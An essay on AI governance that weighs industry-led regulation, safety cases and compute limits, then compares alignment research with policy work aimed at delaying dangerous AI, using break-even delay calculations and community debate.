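AI companies know the most about frontier AI, so governments need their help to write rules, and the companies can use that role to favor themselves. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tech Trenches' *The AI Regulator Funded by the Labs It Inspects* objects that the industry would provide most of the money and help design the first tests. Hassabis based his proposal on FINRA, which American brokerages fund to police themselves. The law professor Andrew Tuch read FINRA's disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only 18 investment bankers, none of them for advising on a public merger. Hassabis does want independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests designed without the companies, but he sets no date for those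 tests.

Rules can also protect large companies from competitors. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that leading companies can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that audits require, whereas developers who publish their models' weights may not. If those developers gave up, a few companies and the officials who license them would control the most powerful AI. Some proposals limit this problem by exempting smaller companies. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, for example, covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but it therefore wouldn't cover a smaller company that built something dangerous.

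A weak federal law can do harm by replacing stronger state laws. The same draft would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, and its own auditing and transparency requirements would expire then unless Congress renewed them. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that federal law override state law only on the specific safety functions the federal law covers. Bullock says the October draft that Anthropic backed would also have overridden some state laws.

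Finally, officials could abuse the power to block models. They could block a model from a company that had criticised the president while approving a similar one from a friendlier company, and bad faith would be hard to prove because safety evidence is so uncertain. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process can make officials publish their reasons and let companies appeal, but officials would still be unsure how dangerous a model is. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable until the science improves.

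### Whether to rely on safety cases

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Under one popular proposal, outside auditors would review a company's safety case before it deployed a model, and the company would have to stop development if they were not convinced. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) explains why the AI Futures Project opposes relying on this proposal.

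Westover's first objection is that blocking dangerous deployments comes too late. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms even if it never deployed the model, and a halt might not take effect as quickly as planned. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to other countries than accepting the losses of a slowdown now. The rule might discourage companies from releasing models or running tests in which the models could misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

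His second, more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. They could also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety, or halt development for so long that an adversary got ahead.

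Amodei's proposals partly answer the first objection. He wants mandatory risk assessments that cover security whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also wants the waiting period, which would apply even to a model that passes every test. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed wait is too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

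The second objection is harder to answer. A few months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had themselves called a limit on assessed risk the ideal system, if governments could run it well. Westover doesn't reject risk assessment either, but thinks slowing down is too urgent to wait for the science of risk assessment to mature. As a stopgap, he suggests barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or cutting the compute they use for that research to zero or to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026.

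Auditors can check those limits without judging whether a model is safe, which makes them a better choice for the next year or two. But the limits don't reward safety. A company that adopted an alignment method needing 10 percent more compute would get no extra allowance, and would have to fit the method into a smaller one. The limits also only postpone the judgement that Westover distrusts, because somebody will have to decide when it is safe to lift them.

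## Whether the next person or dollar should go to alignment or policy

Someone choosing between alignment research and policy work can compare the two in researcher-years. A new alignment researcher adds one researcher-year for each year left before dangerous AI arrives, while someone who delays its arrival by a year adds one for every working alignment researcher. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues relied mainly on this comparison when they urged researchers to work on buying time instead of on alignment.

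Akash Wasil, one of the three, also posted their argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One reader, Emrik, wrote that no sentence had ever changed their mind so much so fast. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time, but still thought looking into it was a high priority.

### The break-even delay

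Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and 1,000 equally productive people work on alignment. One more researcher adds 5 researcher-years. One day of net delay gives each of the 1,000 another day, which adds 2.7 researcher-years. A policy worker therefore breaks even by moving the date about 1.8 days. In general,

break-even delay = years left ÷ number of alignment researchers.

With one year left instead of five, a new researcher adds only one researcher-year, and the break-even delay falls to about 0.4 days. The policy worker also has only one year to achieve that delay, so each year of policy work must produce about nine hours of delay in both cases. Before accounting for how long each kind of work takes to have an effect, short timelines therefore favour neither field.

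Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain the equivalent of 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research. They were already revising the estimate when they published it. In a field of about 300 people, it implies that one person's year of work on buying time would delay dangerous AI by two to six days.

Nine hours a year is a low bar for one person, but it adds up across a whole field. By one count, about 500 people work on AI safety governance, and to break even over five years they would together have to postpone dangerous AI by two and a half years. The two-month delay that Lifland expects from Amodei's waiting period would give 1,000 alignment researchers another 167 researcher-years, whereas the 500 people could have contributed 2,500 in that time by doing alignment research themselves. This comparison leaves out everything else that policy achieves, and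 the next person may do much better or worse than the average one. But it shows that policy isn't necessarily the better choice just because a delay helps everybody.

### The chance of winning a delay

A policy worker usually contributes to a delay by slightly raising the chance that a government adopts a rule. To break even, the worker must raise that chance by the break-even delay divided by the rule's net delay. The table uses the net delays from earlier estimates and assumes both pauses happen at the start of takeoff.

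| Rule | Net delay | Increase needed with five years left | Increase needed with one year left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | 2 months | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| One-year pause, normal chip growth | 5.2 months | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| One-year pause, no chip growth during it | 12 months | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Ten-year international agreement | 10 years | 0.05 points | 0.01 points |

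Few people could raise the chance of a federal law by the required three percentage points. A ten-year agreement requires an increase of only 0.05 points, or one in 2,000. Ambitious agreements therefore look best in this calculation, but nobody can tell whether a particular campaigner would raise the chance of one by that much or not at all.

Plausible corrections can also reverse the answer. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a policy worker has a 10 percent chance of causing a 60-day pause that would not otherwise happen.

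1. If the whole pause counts, the expected delay is 6 days, more than three times the break-even figure.
2. In Gan's model, a pause of that length at the start of takeoff gives a net delay of only about 22 days when chips keep accumulating. The expected delay falls to 2.2 days, still a little above 1.8.
3. If there is also a 2 percent chance that the work backfires and brings dangerous AI 60 days closer, the expected delay falls by another 1.2 days, to 1.0. The person would do more good in alignment research.

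Alignment research can backfire in the same way. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, a forum post for effective altruists, argues that much alignment research also makes AI more capable. In the example with 1,000 researchers, a new researcher whose work brought dangerous AI 1.8 days closer would make no net contribution. Max Clarke, another commenter on the 2022 argument, found it surprisingly hard to think of ideas that would help alignment research without also helping capability research.

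Alignment research also has multiplier effects. A researcher who makes 1,000 colleagues 0.1 percent more productive adds as much as one more researcher would. Emrik suggested that a useful idea can spread through the field this way, since each person who learns it gives others more reason to learn it. That favours doing alignment research early.

### Who should switch

Larsen and colleagues thought the best alignment researchers were plausibly more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. If ten of the 1,000 researchers are each worth 100 ordinary ones, the field does the work of 1,990 ordinary researchers. With five years left, an ordinary researcher who switches to policy would then have to buy 0.9 days to make up for the lost research, while one of the ten would have to buy 92 days.

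They therefore advised people with some chance of becoming exceptional to stay in alignment, and everyone else to buy time. They thought that six to twelve months of trying would often show which group a person belonged to, but conceded that it is extremely hard to tell who among the top tenth of junior researchers will be exceptional. A newcomer with a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 ordinary researchers would contribute, on average, a typical share of the field's output, which puts the break-even delay back at 1.8 days.

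They think alignment research needs abstract thinking and a tolerance for long periods of confusion with little guidance, while buying time relies more on designing experiments, building on other people's ideas, communicating well and understanding how AI researchers think. A commenter objected that alignment research also needs good experimenters, so the advice could draw away the people who test alignment ideas.

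People may differ just as much in their ability to buy time. Emrik thought this ability depended on social influence, which tends to be concentrated in a few people. Larsen's group accepted that some of the hardest projects might need exceptional people, but expected this to be less true than in alignment. They thought a typical graduate of an alignment training programme could demonstrate a known problem in a real model, but probably couldn't invent a new approach to alignment.

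### Whether alignment is easier to enlarge than AI is to slow

Linch's comparison of 300 alignment researchers with 30,000 capability researchers suggests that adding to the small group is easier than slowing the large one. Clarke replied that perhaps only 30 alignment researchers and 3,000 capability researchers were advancing their fields. The other 270 alignment researchers could then each try to influence about eleven of those 3,000.

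Emrik argued that the number of capability researchers doesn't affect the choice between alignment and policy, because it sets the deadline for both. Linch answered that slowing AI conflicts with those researchers' interests much more directly than alignment research does. If making a model safe were as easy as installing a free software package, every leading company would probably do it, and might even be grateful. But asking people to stop building AI gets harder as more of them earn their living from it.

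Both are partly right. As Emrik said, the value of a day's delay depends on how many people do alignment research, but the effort needed to secure the delay probably rises with the number of people who oppose it. If 1,000 people work on alignment, 30,000 work on capability and everyone in a group is equally useful, a policy worker would have to persuade 30 capability researchers to quit to match one new alignment researcher. Persuading one capability researcher to move into alignment would achieve slightly more than either.

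Linch's objection is therefore strongest against persuading people one at a time. A law applies to all 30,000, though it also gives their employers a reason to fight it together. In 2025 the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists worked on the European Union's digital laws, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

Another commenter thought the alignment field was small enough to double fairly easily. Doubling a field of 1,000 for five years adds 5,000 researcher-years, as much as a five-year delay would. But it adds no time for research that must be done in sequence, and the new people would need training first.

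### Policy work that does harm

Habryka, commenting on the post by Larsen and colleagues, thought the world would be much worse if more people followed their advice, even though he considered buying time among the best options for himself. He feared that a community that spent most of its time on something like political advocacy would quickly stop thinking clearly, and that its members would be tempted to exaggerate or lie. Warnings about very powerful AI also seemed to him to make people want to help build it so that they would have a say in how it was used. He believed that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped those companies build AGI faster.

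Jan Kulveit was especially worried about newcomers. He thought anyone a forum post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the most consequential policy work. He thought the field needed people who understood both the technical and the strategic problems, and that an influx of people who understood neither could easily do harm. Clarke added that someone who fails at alignment research has lost little compared with taking an ordinary programming job, but failed outreach may make AI researchers less willing to cooperate later.

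In 2022, a safety researcher at an AI company asked at least 19 people to explain why alignment was worth working on, and only two gave an argument he didn't consider clearly flawed. Many couldn't explain why a more capable model, trained to do what users want, wouldn't keep doing it. Advocates now have better evidence and can cite warnings from the companies' own leaders, but an inexperienced advocate can still ask for a bad law.

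Larsen's group agreed with many of these concerns. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, said that many of the projects carried serious risks and would work only if people did them extremely well. The group thought one or two very competent teams would probably be enough to organise meetings between alignment researchers and AI companies, but that three kinds of work had room for many more people: demonstrating alignment failures in real models, making the arguments about risk more concrete, and finding flaws in proposed alignment methods.

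All three are largely technical research, so their advice to most researchers was less drastic than "leave alignment for policy" suggests. One commenter estimated that, by their broad definition, close to half of the alignment field was already buying time, compared with the 20 percent they had assumed. The commenter included safety staff at AI companies, who may persuade their employers to hold back a dangerous model.

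In another response to *Ways to buy time*, a critic thought that about half the proposed projects would do harm if done badly. The critic considered the other half good ideas, but said that safety and governance teams inside the companies were already working on them and were much better placed to do so. An outsider writing a safety standard, for example, may not know which requirements a company could meet. *Ways to buy time* itself encouraged people to support or join those teams, though it also warned that doing so might help make AI more capable.

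### Why each kind of work needs the other

Larsen and colleagues anticipated the objection that people solve problems by working on them, not by hoping somebody else will do it later. They answered that a delay also helps those already working on the hardest parts of alignment. Their argument holds only if people are doing this work, because a year's delay does not advance alignment research by itself.

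How far people should move into policy can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose a fixed group divides itself between alignment and policy, and s is the share in policy. Let m be the hours of alignment research that one hour of policy work gains when everybody else does alignment research. If every policy worker buys the same delay, then compared with a group that does only alignment research,

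total research = (1 − s) × (1 + ms).

The first factor is the share of people still doing research, and the second is how much longer they have. Total research is largest when the share of the group in policy is s = ½ × (1 − 1/m). If policy work gains two hours for each hour spent (m = 2), a quarter of the group should do it. Under this formula, the policy share never exceeds half, however effective policy workers are, because researchers are needed to use the time gained.

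If each hour of policy work gains 1.5 to 5 hours, as Larsen's group estimated in 2022, the best share of people to have working on policy is 17 to 40 percent. The group recommended 40 to 60 percent, but even its 5-hour figure supports only the bottom of that range. It called several of the estimate's assumptions conservative, and a higher estimate would bring the best share closer to 50 percent. However, the later people to join a campaign probably add less than the first, which lowers the best share.

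More than half might still be right if policy also makes companies use alignment methods. Larsen's group doubted that they would do so by default. If OpenAI or DeepMind had developed AGI within the next few years, the group would have given each of several proposed methods only about a 20 percent chance of being in use. Suppose that a safe outcome requires researchers to have a method ready and companies to use it, and that the two chances are independent:

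| Chance a method is ready | Chance companies use it | Chance of both | If readiness rises 10 points | If use rises 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| 60% | 20% | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 16% | 9% |

The next person or dollar adds more in policy if an alignment method is likely to be ready but unlikely to be used, and more in research if companies would use any method that worked but researchers probably won't have one. So people who disagree about where the next person should go may agree about how the two kinds of work combine, and disagree only about which is scarce.

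Automated research could change which kind of work is scarce. If AI systems did as much useful alignment work as 9,000 additional people, the break-even delay with five years left would fall from 1.8 days to about four hours, making a delay more valuable compared with another human researcher. AI also can't speed up agreement between politicians as easily as experiments. But if people can't tell whether the automated work is any good, alignment researchers who can check it may be the scarcest people.

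### What different people conclude

Greenblatt's focus on Plans C and D, in which political will is scarce, favours work inside AI companies. Their staff can both do alignment research and get their employer to use it, so a good hire may raise both chances in the table. But employees depend on the company's leaders, who may ignore them or have them make models more capable instead.

Greenblatt makes creating political will the main task only in Plan E, but the 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that it should already come first. According to the post, most of the people who enforce AI policy don't believe the problem exists, and serious regulation, even in a single country, would probably remove most of the risk. The post's aim is to move from Plan D to Plan A. Under a revised 2026 estimate, that move would still lower the risk of an AI takeover from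 about 45 to 19 percent. The author runs a think tank that does this kind of advocacy and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

Much of the post's case is against more policy papers, not alignment research. The director of one of Washington's few AI policy groups counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates in US AI governance in 2025, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count excluded government employees and technical alignment researchers. Someone already writing policy papers could therefore move into advocacy without taking anyone away from alignment.

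Individual advocates sometimes achieve a lot. One person working for the campaign group ControlAI in Canada brought together members of parliament from several parties, and a series of hearings on superintelligence followed. But delaying AI development would take much more than hearings, and persuasion is usually slow. In a well-known study of canvassing, a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. An adviser who hears about AI risk once, among many other concerns, will probably not change a government's policy.

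A critic of the post doubted that today's best practices would be enough, but still thought that a fair number of researchers below the top level should move into advocacy if they were competent at it and had an opportunity. This is close to the 2022 advice, but with a stricter condition on ability.

MIRI's turn to public outreach follows from its view that alignment may take decades. If researchers can't finish the work in the time left, adding another one helps little unless somebody also secures a very long delay. One forum writer with a similar view guessed that people could solve alignment within 50 years but would build lethal AI in 5 to 15. On those estimates, neither doubling the speed of research nor delaying AI by a year or two would be enough, unless the short delay led to a longer one. Someone less certain that the work takes decades has more reason to value both faster research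 and short delays.

The difficulty of alignment also affects which policy work is useful. A commenter on *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* thought alignment was turning out easier than expected, and argued that governance should therefore focus on misuse and preventing war. Policies that delay AI matter most if alignment is hard. "More policy" is therefore incomplete advice, because an advocate who misjudges how hard alignment is may spend years on the wrong law.

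### Training time and money

A newcomer to alignment who needs two years of training contributes three researcher-years before a deadline five years away, and none before a deadline one year away. Policy newcomers also face a delay, because they have to learn how governments work and earn officials' trust, and legislation then takes more time. On the shortest timelines, people who are already good at either kind of work should usually stay where they are. The 0.4-day break-even figure is useful only to someone who could affect a decision within that one year.

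*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, considers how much people can achieve if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if automation is two to ten years away, with direct work most effective toward the short end of that range and funding toward the long end.

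People often favour preparing for short timelines because the risk is higher and fewer people are prepared for it. Forethought replies that longer timelines give the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. If that continued from 2027 to 2035, its resources would grow to two to six times their size. Governments and other donors would probably also be more focused on the problem by then, which would lower the risk but reduce how much one more person could contribute.

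Forethought also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation came in 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would then do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely would need only half that reduction in 2027. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet its condition and should concentrate on short timelines.

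Forethought expects people concerned about AI safety to be fairly rich if automation comes by 2027, because many have invested in AI companies. These donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time, since new projects need trained people. Money is more useful if takeoff is slow enough for donors to pay for AI systems to do alignment research, because they can then run many copies without recruiting or training anybody.

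Donors have a reason to fund policy early and keep some money for alignment later. Advocates need years to build relationships with officials, and those relationships have to be in place before a crisis makes a new law possible. Money saved for automated alignment research could buy far more work later than it would today, but it will buy nothing if takeoff ends before anyone can spend it.
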